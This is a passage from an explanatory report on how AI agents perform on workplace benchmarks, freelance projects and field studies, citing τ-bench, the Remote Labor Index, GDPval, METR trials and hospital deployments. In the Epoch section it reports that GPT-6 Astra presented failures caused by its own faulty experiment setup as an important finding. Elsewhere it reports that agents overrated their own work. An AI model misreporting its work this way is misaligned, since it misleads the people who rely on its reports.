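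Real agents lie between these extremes. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's simulated shop requests on one attempt. If the requests had all been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 2%. It was actually just under 25%, so its failures were partly concentrated in particular tasks. In the insurance test, the correctness of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by roughly 20% when they had to succeed four times.

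In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from accuracy. They average (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. They also measure safety, how well agents predict their own failures, and robustness, for example by dividing accuracy on reworded requests by accuracy on the originals. Across 15 models released over two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy. They conclude that consistency and predictability most need research. Better generalisation would not necessarily fix a model that gives different results under identical conditions.

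Scores on newer versions of τ-bench vary widely with the material. The best single-attempt score on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* was 80.0% on 20 November 2026. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) is harder because the agent has to search a bank's documents for the rules and even for the names of its tools. Sierra, the company behind the tests, put the room for improvement on *τ-Knowledge* at about 63 points, which implies a best score of about 37%. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%.

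### How errors add up over many steps

A similar calculation applies within a single task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. This again assumes that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects them.

Agents complete far more long tasks when they can fix their own errors. An agent that fixes half its errors has an effective success rate of 99% per step and completes 61% of 50-step tasks. If it fixes nine in ten, it completes 90%. Dsouza and colleagues found that agents made at least one tool error in 32% of conversations, and even the three most accurate models did so in 20% to 40%. Models that recovered from these errors more often tended to give more correct answers.

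The results by task length don't fit the simple calculation either. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, the average success rate of closed-weight models fell from about 35% on four-step tasks to just under 20% on 16-step ones. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, the rate on 16-step tasks would have been about 1.5%. Long tasks are harder, but much of the difficulty seems to lie in a few decisions that even short tasks contain.

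An agent can only fix errors it notices. A misspelt search returns an error message, but when Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the wrong incident, every tool returned a success message. Some errors, such as emailing the wrong customer, also can't be undone.

### Which failures are generalisation failures

Tool errors are the least like failures of generalisation. Many amount to typing mistakes, which good agents correct. Others come from the connection between the model and its scaffold. In the insurance test, GPT OSS 120B left 24% of tasks unfinished, often because it returned an empty reply. A firm could fix much of this with better software around the same model.

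Missing local knowledge counts as a failure to generalise only if the agent could have found the information, which excludes a finance department's unwritten conventions. The models that invented insurance products did fail to generalise, because they had access to the guidelines and enough skill to answer the more conventional questions.

Rule-breaking is more often a real generalisation failure. In the IT support tasks of EnterpriseOps-Gym, models passed 54% of the checks on the main goal but only 30% of those on permissions and procedures, even though the rules were in their instructions. An experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests one reason. When they removed the shop's rules from GPT-4o's instructions, its score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so it had mostly been relying on common sense. When they removed the airline's more arbitrary rules, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A model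 that follows rules mainly when they match its expectations will do worst at firms with unusual rules. The experiment is from 2024, but the low scores on procedures in 2026 are consistent with it.

Planning failures are harder to classify. Agents skipped lookups, stopped before finishing the work or omitted a follow-up that the rules required. The scaffold explains some of these failures, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when it had to write a plan first. The rest are generalisation failures only if capable office workers new to the company would avoid them, for example by noticing that Tanaka's incident had the wrong name on it.

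### How far to trust the scores

Simulated users behave more predictably than real customers. In τ-bench, one simulated user accepted the agent's choice of lamp without checking that it matched the request. Dsouza and colleagues revised their simulated underwriter until professionals judged more than 90% of its conversations realistic, but it still answers every question patiently and never changes its request.

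Task selection can lower or raise scores. The EnterpriseOps-Gym team removed easy tasks, which lowers scores. Zhong and colleagues removed requests with missing files, dead links or unclear aims, because nobody could repeat them fairly. An employee has to ask colleagues about such requests, so the remaining tasks probably make agents look better than they were in that office.

Models grade some kinds of work better than others. For written work, the EnterpriseClawBench grader's ranking agreed fairly well with people's (a correlation of 0.79). For slides, web pages and other visual work, the correlation was −0.26, although each figure is based on only 24 examples. Database checks avoid this problem but can contain wrong answers. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks had known faults in their grading or wording. *TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton leaderboard,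 also dropped one scaffold's results because the scaffold's file of worked examples included test items.

The evidence comes from very few firms, and all but one are simulated. The real one is an AI start-up whose staff already use agents every day, so its results are weak evidence of how agents would perform at a hospital or a car maker. Zhong and colleagues also can't release their data, so outsiders can't check the tasks.

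Most of the organisations involved in these benchmarks sell related products or services. ServiceNow sells workflow software, Snorkel AI sells data and evaluation services, and Sierra builds and deploys agents, according to its *τ³-Bench*. The data company Turing advertises its part in EnterpriseOps-Gym in *Powering ServiceNow’s EnterpriseOps-Gym*. Low scores help to sell training data, and a demanding test makes a vendor's own agents look serious. The independent rerun by Artificial Analysis offers some protection because it confirms that leading models fail about half of these tasks, but it used the same tasks and checks, so it would repeat any faults in them.

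## Commissioned work: how AI output compares with that of paid professionals

Most graders in simulated workplaces check whether an agent changed the right records, which is little evidence of whether a client would pay for its floor plan or advertisement. To find out, researchers collect work that professionals have already done, give an AI model the same instructions and files, and ask people to compare the results.

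Two tests of this kind, published about a month apart in autumn 2025, produced results that seemed to contradict each other. The best model nearly matched experienced professionals on OpenAI's GDPval, but the best agent on the Remote Labor Index did acceptable work on only one project in 40.

### Blind comparisons on well-specified tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GDPval in a 2025 paper of the same name. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering, in the sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. A model gets the request and any reference files, and produces work such as a report, spreadsheet or slides. An expert from the same occupation then compares the two versions without knowing which is the model's.

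The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the model's version wins or ties. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%, and GPT-5 scored 38.8%. Because a tie counts for both sides, two equally good professionals would each score slightly over 50% against the other (55% if they tied on 10% of tasks). By that standard, Opus 4.1 was a little below an experienced professional. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

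GPT-5.4's score of 83% on GDPval doesn't mean it could do 83% of a lawyer's job, because the test covers only work done at a computer, and each request explains what the client wants and comes with the necessary files. The model makes one attempt, so it never has to question a colleague or revise a draft after criticism. In most jobs, working out what somebody wants takes a good part of the day. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave it shorter requests with less context.

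Researchers also disagree about which work such a test should sample. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, finance and biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra led it in late November 2026. This selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it is less useful for judging whether AI can spread across industries, because they deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate.

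### Freelance projects and a client's standard

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests whether a client would accept an AI agent's work as finished. To build the benchmark, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work, usually for much less than the original fee. After adding some work from elsewhere and removing unsuitable projects, they had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis.

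Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals reported taking a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The largest projects took over 100 hours and cost over $10,000. In one project, the client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model with realistic pictures in two colours of gold. In another, a tree-care company needs a 60-second animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover.

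For each project, three human evaluators independently compare the agent's files with the professional's. They rate the agent's work as worse than a reasonable client would accept, as good as the professional's, or better than the professional's, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. Evaluators therefore judged each project as a whole, taking about 11 minutes on average. They agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly everything fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The team also rechecked all the work that evaluators had marked as successful,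 which is a better safeguard.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. GPT-5 reached 1.7%. Manus's six projects had cost clients $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the $143,991 for the whole collection, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper projects.

Many of the failures were crude. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. Other submissions included a house that looked different from one picture to the next, or a floor plan that did not match the client's sketch. Agents often failed because they could not check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game.

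### Why the two tests disagreed

GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval and, at about the same time, 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Missing information is unlikely to explain the gap, because both tests supply what the worker needs. For the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who did each job also provided the brief and the files.

The kind of work explains much more. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or slides, which a model can produce by writing text or code. Many freelance projects require 3D modelling, video editing or technical drawing, where the worker must use graphical software and look at the result. The few successes in the index fit this explanation, because they included written reports, code for interactive charts, simple images and sound editing. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as the server side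 of websites. This removed some programming, one of AI's strengths.

The two tests are also scored differently. A GDPval expert chooses the better of two versions, so a flawed AI report can win if the professional's is worse. In the index, an agent's work has to satisfy a client, and one serious fault can make an otherwise good project fail. The index's projects are also longer, so there are more places for such a fault to occur.

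The results of the two tests are therefore compatible. By late 2025, models could write a good memo from complete instructions but could rarely finish a mixed job involving drawings, sound or video. Mazeika and colleagues drew a similar distinction, taking GDPval as evidence that AI could assist professionals rather than complete whole projects for them.

In the index, the professional's work counts as acceptable by definition, and nobody measured how often a second freelancer with the same brief would match it. Some probably would not, so a competent human may score below 100%.

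### From six projects to about a hundred

The best automation rate has risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year. The last column below shows each percentage as a number of projects out of 240.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
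| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Early press coverage, including an article in The Decoder, put Fable 5 at 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining projects. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists Fable 5 at 15.8%.

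*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that the November figure comes from the comparison Anthropic published when it launched Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, a difference of one project. The comparison did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) singled out Fable 5.2's gain on the index as large and important, while some other benchmarks showed little improvement over Opus 5.5.

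Chance cannot explain a rise of this size. With 240 projects, the standard error of a 41.3% score is about 3 points, and the increase since July is over 25. Memorised answers are also an unlikely cause, because the designers keep 230 projects private and internet searches turn up none of the briefs. Memorising the solutions to all ten public projects would add at most 4.2 points to a model's score.

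### Better models or better working conditions

Some of the improvement came from changes in how the evaluators ran the agents. The computing budget was $30 per project in the original tests. In July 2026 it was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which cost more for the same amount of text. Agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. They ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, scaffolds that programmers use every day, with an added tool for clicking and typing in graphical software.

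The team also added a second agent as a critic. It opens the finished files, takes screenshots, compares them with the brief and sends the work back for changes until it approves the work or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because the agents doing the work tended to overrate it. The critic addresses the agents' inability to check their work, which had caused many of the failures in 2025.

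Nobody has published results for an old model under the new conditions, which would separate the two causes, but the July scores allow a rough division. Opus 4.8 scored 4.1 points more than Opus 4.6 had, a gain that combines the effects of a better model, a better scaffold, a larger budget and the critic. Fable 5 then scored 7.5 points more than Opus 4.8. Both ran in Claude Code with a critic, so the 7.5 points come from the model and its larger budget. Changes to the scaffold can therefore explain at most about a third of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8%, unless Fable 5 was better at using the new tools, which is itself a property of the model.

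An earlier comparison had the opposite result. GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it also controlled the screen. That difference is only two projects, which is too few to support a conclusion about either scaffold.

Spending more does not always improve results. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "high" effort setting and $44.70 at its maximum. It scored lower at the maximum than at the next setting down.

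Cost also affects whether a success rate is useful to a firm. If every freelance project had used Fable 5's full $150 budget, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 at its 15.8% success rate. The freelancers charged $633 on average. Actual spending on Fable 5 was lower, because the team chose a limit that most projects would not reach. With the same limit and a success rate of 41.3%, each acceptable result would cost at most $363. The $950 and $363 estimates exclude the time spent finding the acceptable results among the failures.

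### Why the automated judge was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opened both sets of files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, close to the human evaluators' combined rate of 3.3%. They then tested it on two models they had not used to set the threshold.

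| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's figures were 2.9 and 2.3 times too high. A short calculation shows what went wrong. Let p be the share of work that is really acceptable, h the share of acceptable work that the judge accepts, and f the share of unacceptable work that it accepts by mistake. Then

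judge's score = h × p + f × (1 − p)

Even if the judge accepted all of GPT-5.5's acceptable work (h = 1), it must also have accepted at least 12% of the unacceptable work (f) to reach an overall acceptance rate of 17.9%. For the older models, f can't have been much above 3%, because the judge accepted only about 3% of all their work. The same judge was therefore at least three or four times as likely to accept unacceptable work from GPT-5.5 as from the older models.

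Instead, the work had changed. An empty file or a video that stops after eight seconds is easy to reject, but newer models make mistakes that a judge can find only by using the right software properly, which AI agents still do badly. In a bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the model and look at its geometry to catch this.

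This is distribution shift in the judge itself, because the team set its threshold on one mix of failures and then applied it to another. The judge still ranked the models nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could help a developer decide which of two versions is better. It would be unreliable for deciding whether to send work to clients, because at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted were not good enough.

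GDPval has a similar but smaller problem. Its automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for them. Artificial Analysis nevertheless uses a model as the judge in its own version of the test, GDPval-AA. In November 2026, Opus 5.5 still ranked above Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, as Mowshowitz noted, even though Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. The two tests use different tasks, so the judge may not be the reason their results differ. But a firm that wants to know how much work an agent can complete should give more weight to human verdicts than to another model's rankings.

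### Why longer projects were not harder

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

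Here, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 8 hours and a k of 1, a model would complete 89% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

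The Remote Labor Index does not show this pattern. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long the professional had taken, the success rate stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a game by playing it, but they could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

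Length can still matter within each kind of work. Suppose an agent completes 60% of short coding projects and 45% of long ones, but only 5% of short video projects and 3% of long ones. If coding makes up 20% of the short projects and 35% of the long ones, the overall success rate rises from 16% on short projects to about 18% on long ones, even though longer projects are harder in both fields. A firm should therefore be wary of using a time horizon measured on software tasks to predict what an agent can do in its design department.

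*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which covers a wider range of office work, also found that task length has only a modest effect on models' success. Mertens and colleagues took thousands of text-based tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and asked people who do those jobs to judge the models' answers. On tasks that take people three to four hours, models' success rate rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% in the autumn of 2025. Models improved on short and long tasks alike. These success rates are far higher than those on the Remote Labor Index in the same year, as expected, since the study included only text-based tasks and required only minimally sufficient quality.

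METR also scored its tasks for untidiness, using 16 features common in real work, such as unclear feedback, conditions that change during the task and irreversible mistakes. Models did worse on the untidier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. But their scores improved at a similar rate on tidy and untidy tasks, so the gap looked more like a delay than a permanent barrier. Even the untidiest tasks were tidier than a typical research project, so it is unclear whether models are improving at a similar rate on that kind of work.

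METR (2026) has since judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. The limit to verifiable tasks matters because much of a firm's work cannot be checked quickly and reliably.

### Code that passes its tests but not its review

In software, automatic tests provide such a check, but maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project and have to work with the code afterwards, apply a stricter one. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 SWE-bench patches that AI agents had written between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have turned down roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other parts of the program or didn't fully solve the problem, while others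 worked but were badly written.

METR included a control that the Remote Labor Index lacks. It mixed in human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted the agents' results to account for disagreement between reviewers and changes in standards. After the adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate for the agents' patches was still about 24 percentage points below the agents' score on the automatic tests.

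This gap is only partly a failure to generalise. The agents were not told to match each project's style and could not respond to comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. A patch that a maintainer would reject at first might need ten more minutes of work or a complete rewrite.

Newer tests are designed to score patches by the maintainers' standard. FrontierCode 2.0, from the company Cognition, measures whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, according to Franzen. These scores are far below the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, but the two tests also use different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to stricter review.

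### One employer's own work

Epoch AI wanted to know how models would do on work that usually stays inside an organisation, unlike freelance projects, which a client can describe to a stranger. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models in October 2026 on five kinds of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the evaluators judged their work against a checklist of the standards they expect of an employee.

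Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the items on average. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The agents may have met the easier items and missed the ones that determine whether the work is usable. For example, they suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, whereas an experienced researcher would first suspect a fault in the experiment. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while the staff designer made a simple one. The agents did better at coding and data analysis, where the aim was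 clear, than at work that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples.

The clutter resembles Patel's example of the laboratory slides. A capable new designer would probably have inferred the style from the available information, so this looks like a real generalisation failure. The experiment is a less clear case, because a junior researcher might make the same mistake.

Epoch AI's average also excludes basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, so the team removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful but makes progress harder to see in the score.

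A later round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees. Epoch AI is one small organisation whose staff study AI, so its work is not typical of industry. The result is still a useful contrast to the Remote Labor Index, on which Fable 5.2 completed about 99 projects well enough for a client.

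### How a wide gap can close quickly

Acceptance rates can stay near zero for a long time and then rise fast, even if the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a client has ten requirements, an agent meets each one independently with the same probability, and the client accepts the work only if it meets all ten. If that probability is 69%, the client will accept the work about 2.5% of the time (0.69¹⁰). At 83% the acceptance rate is about 16%, and at 91.5% about 41%.

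These are roughly the Remote Labor Index's best scores for October 2025, July 2026 and November 2026. The agent's error rate per requirement nearly halves each time, from 31% to 17% to 8.5%. Real projects don't have ten equal and independent requirements, and the evaluators don't use such a list. But the example shows why a score of 2.5% did not mean that agents had only one-fortieth of the necessary skill. It also suggests how Epoch AI could find 65% of its items met but no usable work.

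The rise weakens the claim that poor generalisation makes the gap hard to close. Developers could not train on the private projects, yet the number that agents could complete went from 6 to about 99 in just over a year, so the agents' skills must have carried over to briefs and files they had never seen. Developers may have trained their models in similar software, such as 3D modelling programs, but that training would still help a firm whose projects involve the same programs.

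However, this progress was in work that comes with a complete brief. Tasks in the index don't require learning a client's unwritten preferences, negotiating, managing a team or maintaining the result for a year. Scores have changed much less on work where local rules matter. For example, the best score on EnterpriseOps-Gym barely changed between July and December 2026.

As Gans's model implies, a firm could use an agent well before the agent succeeds on every project if its successes cluster in recognisable kinds of work, as they did in 2025. If the successes are scattered, someone has to inspect every project, and the remaining faults become harder to see as models improve.

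Hinchcliffe warns against reading the 41.3% as the share of jobs that AI could eliminate, and against extending the trend too far. The best score has doubled roughly every three months, but it can double only once more before reaching its ceiling. The last projects may also be the hardest, with requirements that are badly stated in the brief or that even a second professional would miss.

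## Field studies: what happened in hospitals, software teams and factories

Field studies are the most direct evidence of a deployment gap because they show how AI performs in ordinary work. Even Epoch AI's test of its own office work used tasks chosen for the models. In a working hospital or factory, nobody prepares the cases, and staff can ignore the AI's output, misread it or spend more time checking it than the AI saves. This also makes field studies harder to interpret, because a poor result can come from the model, the people using it or the way they work with it.

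To tell these apart, a researcher needs both the model's accuracy on its own and the result when people use it. In the invoice example, a researcher who knew only that staff accepted 40% of the output could not say how much of the shortfall was due to the agent.

### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get fluids and antibiotics early. Epic, whose software holds patient records in many US hospitals, supplies a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when it is high. In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues tested this model on 38,455 hospital stays at a large academic health system.

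Their main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* reports that Wong and colleagues found 0.63, and that at the threshold for alerting staff the model caught only 33% of the patients with sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* adds that only 12% of its alerts were correct. If 70 of 1,000 patients developed sepsis, a model with these rates would raise about 193 alerts, of which 23 would be correct, and would miss the other 47 patients.

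The AUROC may have been lower because the model's inputs meant something different at the new hospitals, or because Epic had measured something easier. A different share of septic patients can't explain the drop, because AUROC compares a patient with sepsis to one without, however common each is. *Transforming sepsis management* says that patients, medical practices and the quality of records differ between hospitals, which limits how well such models generalise, and that the definition of a case strongly affects the score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies judge the model once per patient, for example by its highest prediction. The model can then get credit for a warning that came after doctors had started treatment.

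The same paper reports that outside checks of Epic's first model found AUROCs ranging from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. A hospital that bought the model based on Epic's figures could therefore have got roughly the performance it expected or a useless model.

Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The lowest is about as good as the first version's best result, so the model now generalises much better. Staff still received many alerts, and most were false, partly because sepsis is uncommon among inpatients. Better generalisation alone would not fix this. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and silence some of the alerts. Hospitals often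 fail to do this testing.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had a different problem: it rejected many of the photographs taken in clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes, and the system checked the images for damage that needed a specialist. Its developers had designed it to reject photographs too poor to judge, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted.

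Many of the clinics had no room dark enough for good retinal photographs. When the system rejected an image, the patient might have to travel to see a specialist on another day. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads, which left people waiting.

The photographs had changed, so this was distribution shift, but the system behaved as its developers intended. A confident answer based on a blurred image could have missed disease. As with the awkward invoices, the refusals would be a generalisation failure only if a specialist could have read the photographs. Hanging a curtain and taking a second photograph might help a clinic more than a better model would.

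### A chatbot and the people who consult it

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of Oxford that tested three language models, alone and with users, on the same medical scenarios written by doctors. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, had to say what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the three models or to a control group that could use any source.

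When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models were weaker at judging urgency. They were right in 56.3% of cases on their own, and people using them were right in fewer than 44.2%.

On the first question, participants using the model scored about 60 points lower than the model did alone. They often left out important details and did not always recognise the right suggestion when the model made it. Doctors expect patients to leave things out and ask about them, so the gap can't simply be put down to user error. A model that can solve a complete case but can't get the facts out of a worried person lacks a skill that capable professionals have and exam questions don't test.

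Bean and colleagues also ran the trial with simulated patients in place of the participants, but the simulations did not predict the real participants' failures. The simulated workplaces described earlier may have the same weakness. The trial used models from 2024, including GPT-4o. Later models may ask better questions, but measuring how much that helps would require a new trial with members of the public.

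### Software that drafts doctors' notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX Copilot, saved clinicians an average of five minutes per visit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that compared DAX and a rival called Nabla with ordinary note-taking. The trial covered 238 doctors in 14 specialties, with about 24,000 visits in each group. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group. The difference for DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

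Doctors used the scribes in only 30% to 34% of visits, and about 15% of those who had one never switched it on. If a scribe made no difference to visits where it was off, Nabla's average saving of 9.5% corresponds to about 29% in the visits where it was on (9.5 / 0.33). The same calculation gives about 5% for DAX. Low use therefore explains why Nabla's average looks modest, but it explains much less about DAX. The margin of error runs from a 9.4% saving to a 5.9% increase for DAX, and from a 1.8% to a 17.2% saving for Nabla. These ranges overlap considerably, so the trial does not establish which product is better.

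Two other studies found savings of less than a minute per note. In one, documentation time per patient fell from 5.3 minutes to 4.5 with DAX, but clinicians spent more time on records after hours. In the other, a scribe called Abridge cut the time per note from 5.1 minutes to 4.2. Since these notes took only about five minutes without a scribe, saving five minutes would mean removing nearly all the work, so Microsoft's five-minute figure must have covered other parts of the visit as well as the note.

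Some of the blame in these studies falls on the models. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported occasional clinically significant mistakes, and a doctor who knows about such mistakes has to read every draft carefully. But doctors were also poor judges of the benefit. In a study of 252 physicians, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but this belief had no overall relationship with the measured change in their time.

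### Experienced programmers with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial found a similar error of judgement among software developers. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each task. Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Using AI instead increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even after finishing the work, they believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

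Outside experts' predictions were less accurate. Economists predicted a time saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%, according to the February 2026 review that also covers the scribes.

An earlier trial of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had the opposite result. Developers recruited through Upwork wrote a small JavaScript web server from scratch 56% faster with the assistant, and they underestimated the benefit. The review attributes the difference between the trials mainly to the type of work. A mature project has conventions and hidden connections that its developers know but a model has to work out, and a new web server has no such history.

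This fits the claim that the models' skill failed to carry over from small tasks to large codebases, but METR's trial does not isolate that cause. The developers spent more time reviewing, fixing and integrating the AI's code than they saved by not writing it, which can happen even when the code is correct. They were also allowed, but not required, to use AI, so a developer who could tell when it was slowing the work down would have stopped using it and lost very little time. Some of the 19% slowdown therefore arose because developers wrongly believed the tool was helping.

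METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that with AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

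Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the trial less reliable. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because METR might tell them to do the work without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks in the no-AI group. If AI saved 4% of the time on 70 tasks and 50% on another 30 of the same length, the true average saving would be about 18%, but the trial would measure 4% if developers held back those 30. Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

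METR estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the results by type of task and developer. Its estimates ranged from 5% to 25%, under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high speedups.

Self-reports give much higher figures. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. The survey and the trials do not strictly contradict each other, because a person can produce more value by taking on work that used to be impractical, without finishing any given task sooner. But developers in the 2025 trial felt faster while they were slower, so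 it would be unwise to take the reported doubling at face value.

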